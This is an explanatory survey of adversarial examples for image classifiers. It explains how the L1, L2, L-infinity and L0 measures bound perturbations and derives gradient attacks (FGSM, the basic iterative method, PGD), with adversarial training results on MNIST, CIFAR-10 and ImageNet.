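# Adversarial examples under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and the open question of sparse changes

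## Adversarial examples and the norms that measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied case is image classification. For example, an attacker slightly changes some pixel values in a photograph that a neural network correctly labels as a cat. The network then labels it as something else, although a person would still see the cat and often couldn't tell the two pictures apart. Since researchers first reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, they have published many papers on how to find such images and how to train models that resist them, partly for practical reasons. A driver-assistance system that misreads an altered road sign is a safety problem, and a malware filter is of little use if a few harmless edits can fool it.

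Before testing a model on "slightly" changed images, researchers have to define "slightly". They usually do this with a norm, a rule that turns the difference between two images into a single number. A change that is small under one norm can be large under another. Limiting the size of a change under one norm may allow a faint change to every pixel but no strong change to any, while a limit under another allows a few strong changes and little else. A model can withstand the first kind of change and still fail under the second, and researchers are still working out why.

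### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels has $hw$ numbers, and a colour image has $3hw$, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each number is a coordinate, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the number of coordinates. The valid images therefore form the box $[0,1]^d$, called the image box. An attacker starts from an image $x$ with true class $y$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$, which has one number per coordinate. The result, $x+\delta$, must stay inside the image box, because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than full intensity.

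The classifier $f$ computes one score per class, $f_1(x), f_2(x)$ and so on, and picks the class with the highest. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one, but attacks often work with the logits directly, through the margin. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on attacks that change few pixels, writes it as

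$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. A positive margin means a correct answer, and the attack has succeeded once the margin drops below zero.

A loss is any number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large, and for this the useful quantity is the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. It has one entry per coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises. For a small perturbation,

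$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i (\nabla_x L)_i \, \delta_i ,$$

so the gradient tells the attacker which coordinates to push, and in which direction. One pass forward through the network and one pass back produce all the entries at once. The approximation gets worse as the changes get bigger.

### What the attacker wants and knows

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) distinguishes targeted attacks, which must make the model output a particular wrong class $t$, from untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder, and how hard depends on the target. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which presented attacks under several norms, therefore reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

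Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture and weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as realistic because earlier work had shown that an attacker with black-box access can train a substitute model, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the original. A threat model specifies both which perturbations the attacker may use and what the attacker knows.

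### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Three of the usual measures are true norms:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to the coordinates. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, regardless of how many others changed by as much. All three are Lp norms, whose parameter $p$ can also take values in between. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) observe in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that most work defaults to 1, 2 or infinity without examining the choice.

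The fourth measure, the L0 count, is the number of nonzero entries of $\delta$. People often call it the L0 norm, but it is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation doubles any norm but leaves the count unchanged. For colour images, one can count either coordinates or pixels. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colours has changed, because they see no point in an attacker who may alter one colour plane but not another. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention, which lets an attacker with a budget of $k$ pixels change up to $3k$ coordinates.

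The budget, written $\varepsilon$ for the norms and $k$ for pixel counts, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. It defines a set of permitted images around $x$, and the shape of this set explains much of how attacks behave. In three dimensions, the L-infinity set is a cube, the L2 set is a ball, and the L1 set is an octahedron with its six corners on the axes. At a corner of the cube, every coordinate has changed by the full $\varepsilon$, while at a corner of the octahedron only one has. L1 attacks therefore tend towards sparse changes, which alter few coordinates, possibly by a lot, and L-infinity attacks tend towards dense changes, which alter many coordinates a little.

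Each coordinate of an image must also stay within a box, between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, point out that an attacker can use only the part of the ball inside this box, and that the difference between that part and the full ball is greatest for L1, where budgets are numerically large. For example, an L1 ball of radius 12 has corners at which one coordinate changes by 12, but no coordinate can change by more than 1, so an attacker must change at least 12 coordinates to use the full budget.

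Unlike the other sets, the L0 set is made of flat pieces that cross at $x$, one for each choice of $k$ pixels to change. For example, if two of three coordinates may change, the set consists of three flat sheets, one for each pair of coordinates. The sheets extend to the walls of the box because L0 counts the changes without limiting their size. For 5 pixels in a 28 by 28 image, Deng and colleagues give the number of choices as about 2.4 trillion.

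The set of images within a fixed pixel budget is not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is true of the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls. Suppose the budget is one pixel, and take two copies of an image, one with only pixel A changed and the other with only pixel B changed. Both are within the budget, but the image halfway between them has A and B each changed by half, so it exceeds the budget. An attacker who wants to switch from A to B must therefore undo the change at A completely before starting the change at B.

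In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) derived the smallest convex set that contains the L0 set. It is the intersection of the image box and an L1-like shape in which moving a coordinate to either wall of the box counts as one unit, however far away that wall is. For a colour pixel, only the most-changed channel counts. The L1 ball is therefore the natural convex stand-in for a limit on the number of changes, though a loose one. For example, the average of 1,024 copies of a CIFAR-10 image, each with a different single pixel changed, lies in the convex set even though every pixel has moved by about a thousandth of the change made to it in its copy.

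### The usual datasets and budgets

Most of the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*) has 60,000 training and 10,000 test greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so $d = 784$. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images in 10 classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each is 32 by 32, giving 1,024 pixels and 3,072 coordinates. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At the common input size of 224 by 224, an image has 50,176 pixels and about 150,000 coordinates.

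On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Computers store colour on an 8-bit scale, so 8/255 means eight steps out of 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, adopted the L-infinity and L2 budgets, along with 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet. These thresholds were already established in the literature and were chosen so that no permitted perturbation should change what the picture shows, though how well any norm tracks human perception is a separate question. The budgets were still in use when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard's adversarially trained models, which learn from adversarial examples generated against them during training. It listed 98 such models for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 20 for CIFAR-10 under L2, and 30 for ImageNet under L-infinity. It had no track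 for L1 or for few-pixel changes.

### A worked comparison on CIFAR-10

One perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image moves every coordinate up or down by 8/255. Another perturbation of the same image turns one black pixel white and leaves the other pixels unchanged.

| | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Coordinates changed | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 | 3,072 | 1,024 |
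| One pixel, black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Usual budget | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 | varies | varies |

The two perturbations have nearly equal L2 norms, $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$ for the dense one and $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for the one-pixel change, but their L1 and L-infinity norms differ greatly. The dense perturbation just fits the L-infinity budget but is about eight times the L1 budget. The one-pixel change uses a quarter of the L1 budget but is about 32 times the L-infinity budget. Both exceed the L2 budget of 0.5, which would allow a change of a little over 2/255 in every coordinate, or about 0.29 in each of the three channels of a single pixel.

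The two lengths nearly match by coincidence, because a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and $(255/8)^2$ is about 1,016. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, a change of 4/255 everywhere has an L2 norm of about 6.1, about the same as flipping twelve pixels from black to white.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give the general relation between the two most popular norms:

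$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The right-hand inequality becomes an equality when all coordinates change by the same amount, and the left-hand one does when only one coordinate changes. In high dimensions, the L-infinity cube fills little of any L2 ball that contains it, and its share of the volume shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. Fawzi and colleagues calculate that a ball with the same volume as the cube has a radius of about $0.48\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For the CIFAR-10 cube, this radius is roughly 0.84, well above the customary L2 radius of 0.5, which fits Bunzel's description of the L2 setting as the weaker threat.

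The L0 count has a limitation too, because a change of 1/255 counts as much as a change from black to white. Duhme and colleagues prefer looser measures of sparsity, based on how concentrated a perturbation is. One of them, the Hoyer measure, compares the L1 and L2 norms and ranges from 0, when all coordinates change equally, to 1, when only one changes. The dense perturbation in the table scores 0 and the one-pixel change scores about 0.99.

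The second perturbation also poses a problem for an attacker who relies on gradients. It moves three coordinates across their entire range, and the gradient measured at the start may not hold along the way. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of the gradient's prediction for one pixel by $\lambda C/2$, where $C$ is the number of colour channels and $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient can change as that pixel changes. Where the gradient changes quickly, the error can be larger than the predicted effect.

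### The two problems attackers solve

Once the norm is settled, there are two ways to pose the search. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging perturbation within a given budget:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j f_j(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

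For a targeted attack, the second problem instead requires the model to output $t$. Under L2, ignoring the box constraint, the answer to the second problem is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the model's output changes.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks, treats fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as two sides of a trade-off between a more confident error and a smaller perturbation. For a fixed-budget attack, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images on which it causes the intended error, or the robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For a minimum-norm attack, they usually report the mean or median size of the perturbations it found; the median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed.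 The size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on an image also determines whether an attack can succeed at a given budget. If that perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.3, a perfect attack succeeds at a budget of 0.5 and no attack can succeed at 0.2. Researchers can also use a fixed-budget attack to look for the smallest perturbation, by repeating the search at different budgets until they find the smallest one that suffices.

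### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A model is robust on an image if it answers correctly for every permitted perturbation, and its true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds. One successful attack shows that the model is not robust on an image, but a failed attack does not show that it is, because a better search might find a perturbation that this one missed. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Likewise, the distance found by a minimum-norm attack is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

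How far the upper bound exceeds the model's true robust accuracy depends on the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports two attacks on the same ImageNet model, each allowed to change up to 50 pixels. The model still classified 40.3% of the images correctly after a random search, but only 30.5% after a gradient-based attack. The random search alone would have overstated the model's robustness by at least 9.8 percentage points, since 30.5% is also an upper bound.

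Computing robust accuracy exactly is impractical for most models. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard under Lp budgets even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, often a very cautious one, by proving that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer. So far, such proofs for few-pixel changes exist on small networks. With a budget of 5 pixels, Deng and colleagues' verifier proved robustness in 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, taking an average of 75 seconds each.

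## Gradient attacks within a fixed budget

Nobody has a practical way to compute the most damaging perturbation within a budget for most neural networks, but a line or two of algebra is enough for a linear score, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Gradient attacks use the fact that a network's loss is roughly linear close to any image, with the gradient in place of the weights. The attacker works out the best step for the linear approximation and uses it against the real network. The fast gradient sign method does this once. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent take many small steps, recomputing the gradient before each one.

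### The best step for a linear score

Suppose an attacker wants to raise a linear score $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, such as a wrong class's score minus the true class's. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to any image changes the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$, so the attacker needs to maximize this sum within the budget.

Under L-infinity, each coordinate may move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. The attacker therefore moves a coordinate up by $\varepsilon$ if its weight is positive and down by $\varepsilon$ if its weight is negative. The best perturbation is $\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$, where the sign function replaces each entry with $+1$, $-1$ or $0$. Each coordinate contributes $\varepsilon |w_i|$, so the total gain is $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, the budget times the L1 norm of the weights.

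Under L2, the coordinates share a single budget, and a larger change to one leaves less for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_i w_i \delta_i \le \|w\|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon \|w\|_2 ,$$

and the two ends are equal when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w$ and uses the full budget. The best perturbation is therefore $\delta = \varepsilon w / \|w\|_2$, with a gain of $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, works through both derivations for a classifier with two classes.

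A unit of change at coordinate $i$ uses one unit of the L1 budget and gains $|w_i|$, so the attacker does best to put the whole budget on the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value, which gains $\varepsilon \|w\|_\infty$. If several coordinates tie, any split of the budget among them is equally good, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes.

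With four coordinates and the weights $(3, -2, 1, 0)$, the results are:

| Norm | Best perturbation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | $\varepsilon \times (1, -1, 1, 0)$ | $6\varepsilon$ |
| L2 | $\varepsilon \times (0.80, -0.53, 0.27, 0)$ | $3.74\varepsilon$ |
| L1 | $\varepsilon \times (1, 0, 0, 0)$ | $3\varepsilon$ |

The gains in the table are not directly comparable, because a budget of $\varepsilon$ means something different under each norm. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets allow a fairer comparison. If all 3,072 weights equal 1, the L-infinity attacker gains about 96, the L2 attacker about 28 and the L1 attacker 12. If a single weight equals 1 and the rest are zero, the L-infinity attacker gains only 0.03 and the L2 attacker 0.5. The L1 formula still gives 12, but Croce and Hein showed that inside the image box the best L1 step must spread over more coordinates. An L-infinity attacker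 therefore gains most when the score depends weakly on many coordinates, and an L1 attacker when it depends strongly on a few.

The three cases belong to one family. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the best step for any Lp norm with $p$ greater than 1. Writing $g$ for the gradient, which takes the place of $w$, it is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g_i) \left( \frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q} \right)^{1/(p-1)}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1 .$$

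The norm with parameter $q$ is the dual of the norm with parameter $p$, and the gain is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, while L2 is its own. The exponent shrinks towards zero as $p$ grows, so in the limit every coordinate moves by the same amount. When $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent grows without bound and the whole budget goes to the coordinate with the largest gradient entry. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, the general form of Cauchy–Schwarz. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives the same result this way.

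### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the fact that, within a fixed L-infinity budget, the possible change to a linear score grows with the number of coordinates. If an image has $n$ coordinates and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the best step raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$ however large $n$ is, so many changes that are each too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Other researchers have since disputed this explanation.

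The effect of a perturbation depends heavily on its direction. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 coordinates, and every weight has magnitude $m$. If each coordinate moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by about $55\varepsilon m$, since 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the score changes by $3{,}072\varepsilon m$. This is why a model can withstand random noise and still fail under a deliberate perturbation of the same size.

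To attack a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big) .$$

They called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient only once and uses only its signs, so a coordinate with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. If a coordinate leaves the range from 0 to 1, the attacker can set it to the nearest limit. This doesn't make the attack less accurate under L-infinity, because each coordinate has its own separate range and the limit is still the best value available to it.

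For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, the method finds the worst perturbation in the L-infinity ball exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images and 99% of those perturbed with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

The method also worked on models with ten classes. On MNIST, again with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it produced an error rate of 99.9% on a shallow softmax classifier, whose logits are linear functions of the input. The error rate was 89.4% on a maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

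Comparing these budgets with later ones takes some care. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read MNIST digits after such a change because most of the pixels start out close to black or white. Preprocessing had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 0.1 is not on the usual scale from 0 to 1 and does not correspond to about 25 steps out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's answer for an ImageNet photograph with a much smaller $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, which matched the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers.

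The same one-step idea works under the other norms. For L2, the attacker adds $\varepsilon \nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$. Lyu and colleagues applied this version to MNIST digits and found the altered images indistinguishable from the originals at first glance. When they made the perturbations ten times larger, some changed the digits in meaningful ways. A 3 became more like an 8, and a 6 lost one part and gained another until it looked like a 5.

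For L1, the step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. It uses the same linear approximation as the fast gradient sign method and differs only in the norm. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, tried this step on an MNIST network with 99.09% accuracy and showed several digits that the network misclassified after a single pixel was changed. They did not report how often the step succeeded, so the examples show only that such failures exist.

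### Training on one-step examples

FGSM takes so little computation that a developer can run it during training. Training on adversarial examples was not new, but earlier researchers had found them with a slow numerical optimisation, which made large experiments difficult. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version, and recomputed the adversarial images as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

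They also tested whether training on random noise of the same size would defend a network against FGSM. They trained one network on images with $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added at random to each pixel, and another with each pixel's noise drawn uniformly from the range between those values. The error rates on FGSM examples were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as an undefended network's. Random noise mostly cancels out in a nearly linear model, so it rarely produces a hard example for the network to learn from.

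Adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary test images. The original maxout network's error rate on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network and a different rule for when to stop training, it averaged 0.782% over five runs. The evidence that adversarial training made the network robust was weaker at this stage, because the 17.9% error rate was measured with the same one-step attack used to generate the training examples.

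### Why many small steps beat one large step

A one-step attack uses the gradient at the original image and assumes that it stays constant out to the edge of the budget $\varepsilon$. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step for L-infinity and the normalised gradient step for L2 reach the maximum loss up to an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. A step ten times shorter therefore has about a hundredth of the error. An attacker who takes ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and recomputes the gradient before each one accumulates roughly a tenth of the error of one full step, as long as the loss curves by a similar amount along the way.

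A small example shows how badly a single step can go wrong. Suppose only two coordinates matter, and write $u$ and $v$ for their changes as fractions of $\varepsilon$, so that both lie between $-1$ and $1$. Suppose also that the loss rises by

$$2u + v - 4uv .$$

At the original image the gradient is $(2, 1)$, so FGSM increases both coordinates by the full budget, to $(1, 1)$. The loss falls by 1, although the linear approximation predicts a rise of 3. The difference comes from the term $-4uv$, which does not affect the gradient at the original image but lowers the loss by 4 at $(1, 1)$.

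An attacker who moves a fifth of the budget at a time ends up somewhere else:

| After step | Position $(u, v)$ | Gradient there | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | (1.2, 0.2) | 0.44 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.56 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.2) | (1.2, −1.4) | 0.92 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0) | (2, −2.2) | 1.6 |
| 5 | (1, −0.2) | (2.8, −3) | 2.6 |
| 9 | (1, −1) | (6, −3) | 5 |

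After two steps, the second entry of the gradient has changed sign, so the attacker reverses direction along that coordinate. From the sixth step on, the first coordinate stays at its limit while the second continues to decrease. The attack ends at $(1, -1)$, where the loss has risen by 5, the most any permitted perturbation can achieve.

Small steps do not always find the best point. If the attacker starts at $(0, 0.8)$ instead, the gradient is $(-1.2, 1)$ and the same procedure ends at $(-1, 1)$, where the loss has risen by only 3. This point is a local maximum, meaning that every small move from it lowers the loss, so the attack stops there even though the opposite corner is better. The usual remedy is to try several starting points.

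### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the repeated version of FGSM while studying whether adversarial images still work after someone prints and photographs them. Their basic iterative method starts at the original image, $x^0 = x$, and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big( x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t)\big) \Big) .$$

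Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current image $x^t$ at each step. The clipping function then adjusts each coordinate separately. If a coordinate is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the function moves it back to that distance, and if it is outside the range of valid pixel values, the function moves it to the nearest valid value.

Kurakin and colleagues worked with pixel values from 0 to 255 and set $\alpha$ to 1, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store. They set the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, which was enough to reach the edge of the budget without making the experiments too slow. For $\varepsilon = 8$, this is 10 steps.

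"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. Even at the smallest budget, 2 out of 255, the one-step method halved the network's accuracy. Larger budgets made little difference up to about 32, then accuracy fell slowly, nearing zero at 128. By then the noise had largely destroyed the picture, and people could not recognise it either. At budgets below 48, the basic iterative method fooled the network more often than the one-step method, with finer perturbations that left the picture intact.

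They also built a targeted version. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make the network label one breed of sled dog as another. The targeted version picks the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image, and raises that probability by subtracting the sign of the gradient of the loss for that class instead of adding it. Even at fairly small budgets, this attack made the network misclassify most images, with more serious errors, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

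### Projected gradient descent

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the iterative attack standard. They pointed out that it is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), an old method for optimising a function under constraints. It is called "descent" because it lowers the negative of the loss, which raises the loss itself. They also added a random start.

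1. Choose a random starting perturbation within the budget. For L-infinity, draw each coordinate's change evenly from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. For L2, draw a random direction and scale it to a length of at most $\varepsilon$. Then cut off any pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current image $x + \delta$.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$, using the best direction for the norm. For L-infinity, replace $\delta$ with $\delta + \alpha \, \text{sign}(g)$. For L2, replace it with $\delta + \alpha g / \|g\|_2$.
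4. Project $\delta$ back onto the ball if it has gone outside, which means replacing it with the nearest point that fits the budget. For L-infinity, cut off each coordinate at $-\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon$. For L2, multiply the whole perturbation by $\varepsilon / \|\delta\|_2$.
5. Clip the altered image to the image box, and go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

The L-infinity and L2 projections change a perturbation differently. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and a step has led to $\delta = (0.6, 0.3)$. The L-infinity projection reduces only the coordinate over the limit and returns $(0.5, 0.3)$. The L2 length of $\delta$ is 0.67, so the L2 projection shrinks both coordinates by the same factor and returns about $(0.45, 0.22)$.

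Clipping pixel values to their valid range never pushes a perturbation back over the budget, because the original values lie within that range and clipping can only move altered values closer to them. For L-infinity, projecting and then clipping also gives the nearest point that satisfies both constraints. Under L2, the result still satisfies both constraints but is not always the nearest such point. This inaccuracy is small and matters less than the corresponding one under L1.

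In step 3, the attacker discards the gradient's length and keeps only its direction or its signs. Gradients can be thousands of times larger on one image than on another, so a step proportional to the gradient would be far too long for some images and far too short for others. Mądry and colleagues said they used sign steps because these make the step size simpler to choose.

The attacker still has to choose $\alpha$ and the number of steps, which together limit how far the attack can travel. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01. Forty steps let each coordinate travel at most 0.4, less than the ball's width of 0.6, while a hundred let it travel 1. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of $8/255$, they took 7 steps of $2/255$ during training and 20 in the hardest test. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a comparison of attacks and defences, used 20 steps of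 $0.15\varepsilon$ for white-box attacks, or $3\varepsilon$ in all. No setting suits every model, and later attacks adjust the step size automatically.

An attacker using restarts runs the whole procedure several times, each from a new random starting point, and counts the image as a failure for the model if any run causes an error.

### Training as a contest between two problems

Mądry and colleagues placed attack and defence in a single formula. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted perturbations. The aim of robust training is to solve

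$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big] ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their true classes. The inner problem, the maximum, is the attacker's: for fixed weights, find the perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer problem, the minimum, is the developer's: find weights for which even the worst permitted perturbation does little harm. If the resulting loss is close to zero, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model on more than a few images. The formula promises nothing about perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, training never produces an image in which any pixel value has moved by more than eight steps out of 255.

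This formulation has a long history in statistics and optimisation, which Mądry and colleagues trace to papers by the statistician Abraham Wald, the earliest from 1939. Two groups had already applied it to adversarial examples in 2015. Lyu and colleagues replaced the inner problem with its linear approximation. The worst-case loss then becomes the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, so training against the attacker penalises large gradients. Shaham and colleagues alternated between changing the images to raise the loss and changing the weights to lower it.

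Shaham and colleagues also compared norms by training three networks, one each with L-infinity, L2 and L1 steps. They tested these networks on 1,203 adversarial MNIST images that had fooled an ordinary network. The L-infinity network classified 80.0% of the images correctly, the L2 network 76.6%, and the L1 network 33.8%. However, the images came from attacks on the ordinary network, and an attacker who knew about the new networks would have attacked those directly. When Shaham and colleagues did this, they used only the one-step sign method.

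Mądry and colleagues considered this kind of test unreliable and pointed to the earlier paper, which had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell the ten digits apart. The reported accuracy was therefore possible only because the attack was weak.

To train the weights against this attacker, Mądry and colleagues run PGD on each training image, replace the image with the result, and then update the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, supports this approach. Under the theorem, roughly, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation, so the developer can ignore how the worst perturbation shifts as the weights change. The theorem requires a smooth loss and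 an exact solution to the inner problem, but the loss of these networks has kinks and PGD finds only approximate solutions, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In practice, the loss on adversarial images still fell steadily during training.

The weak point is the inner problem, because a gradient search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, explains this limit. Training can make the bound small by making the network robust, or merely by making it hard for that particular search to attack.

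### The evidence from 100,000 restarts

To find out how good the lower bound was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random points in the L-infinity ball around the same image. In every run, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. They repeated this from 100,000 starting points for five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

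The runs ended at different points. The distances between these points were close to those expected between random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore contained many separate local maxima, but they were about equally damaging, so an attacker who reached one had little to gain by looking for another.

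Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that a network that withstands PGD also withstands all other first-order attacks, those that use only the loss and its gradient. They compared this to modern cryptography, which guarantees security only against attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. Since nearly everyone in machine learning optimises with gradients, security against attackers who do the same would be worth having.

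The restarts support the conjecture but don't prove it. They all used the same search, on a handful of images and under one norm, so they could have missed a more damaging perturbation in a region the search rarely reaches. The paper acknowledges that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, and argues only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

### The robust accuracies reported in 2017

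On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, FGSM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 95.6% under FGSM. Stronger attacks lowered its accuracy to 93.2% with a single run of 40 steps and to 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps each.

On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255 and a wide residual network. Its accuracy depended heavily on both the training and the attack:

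| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

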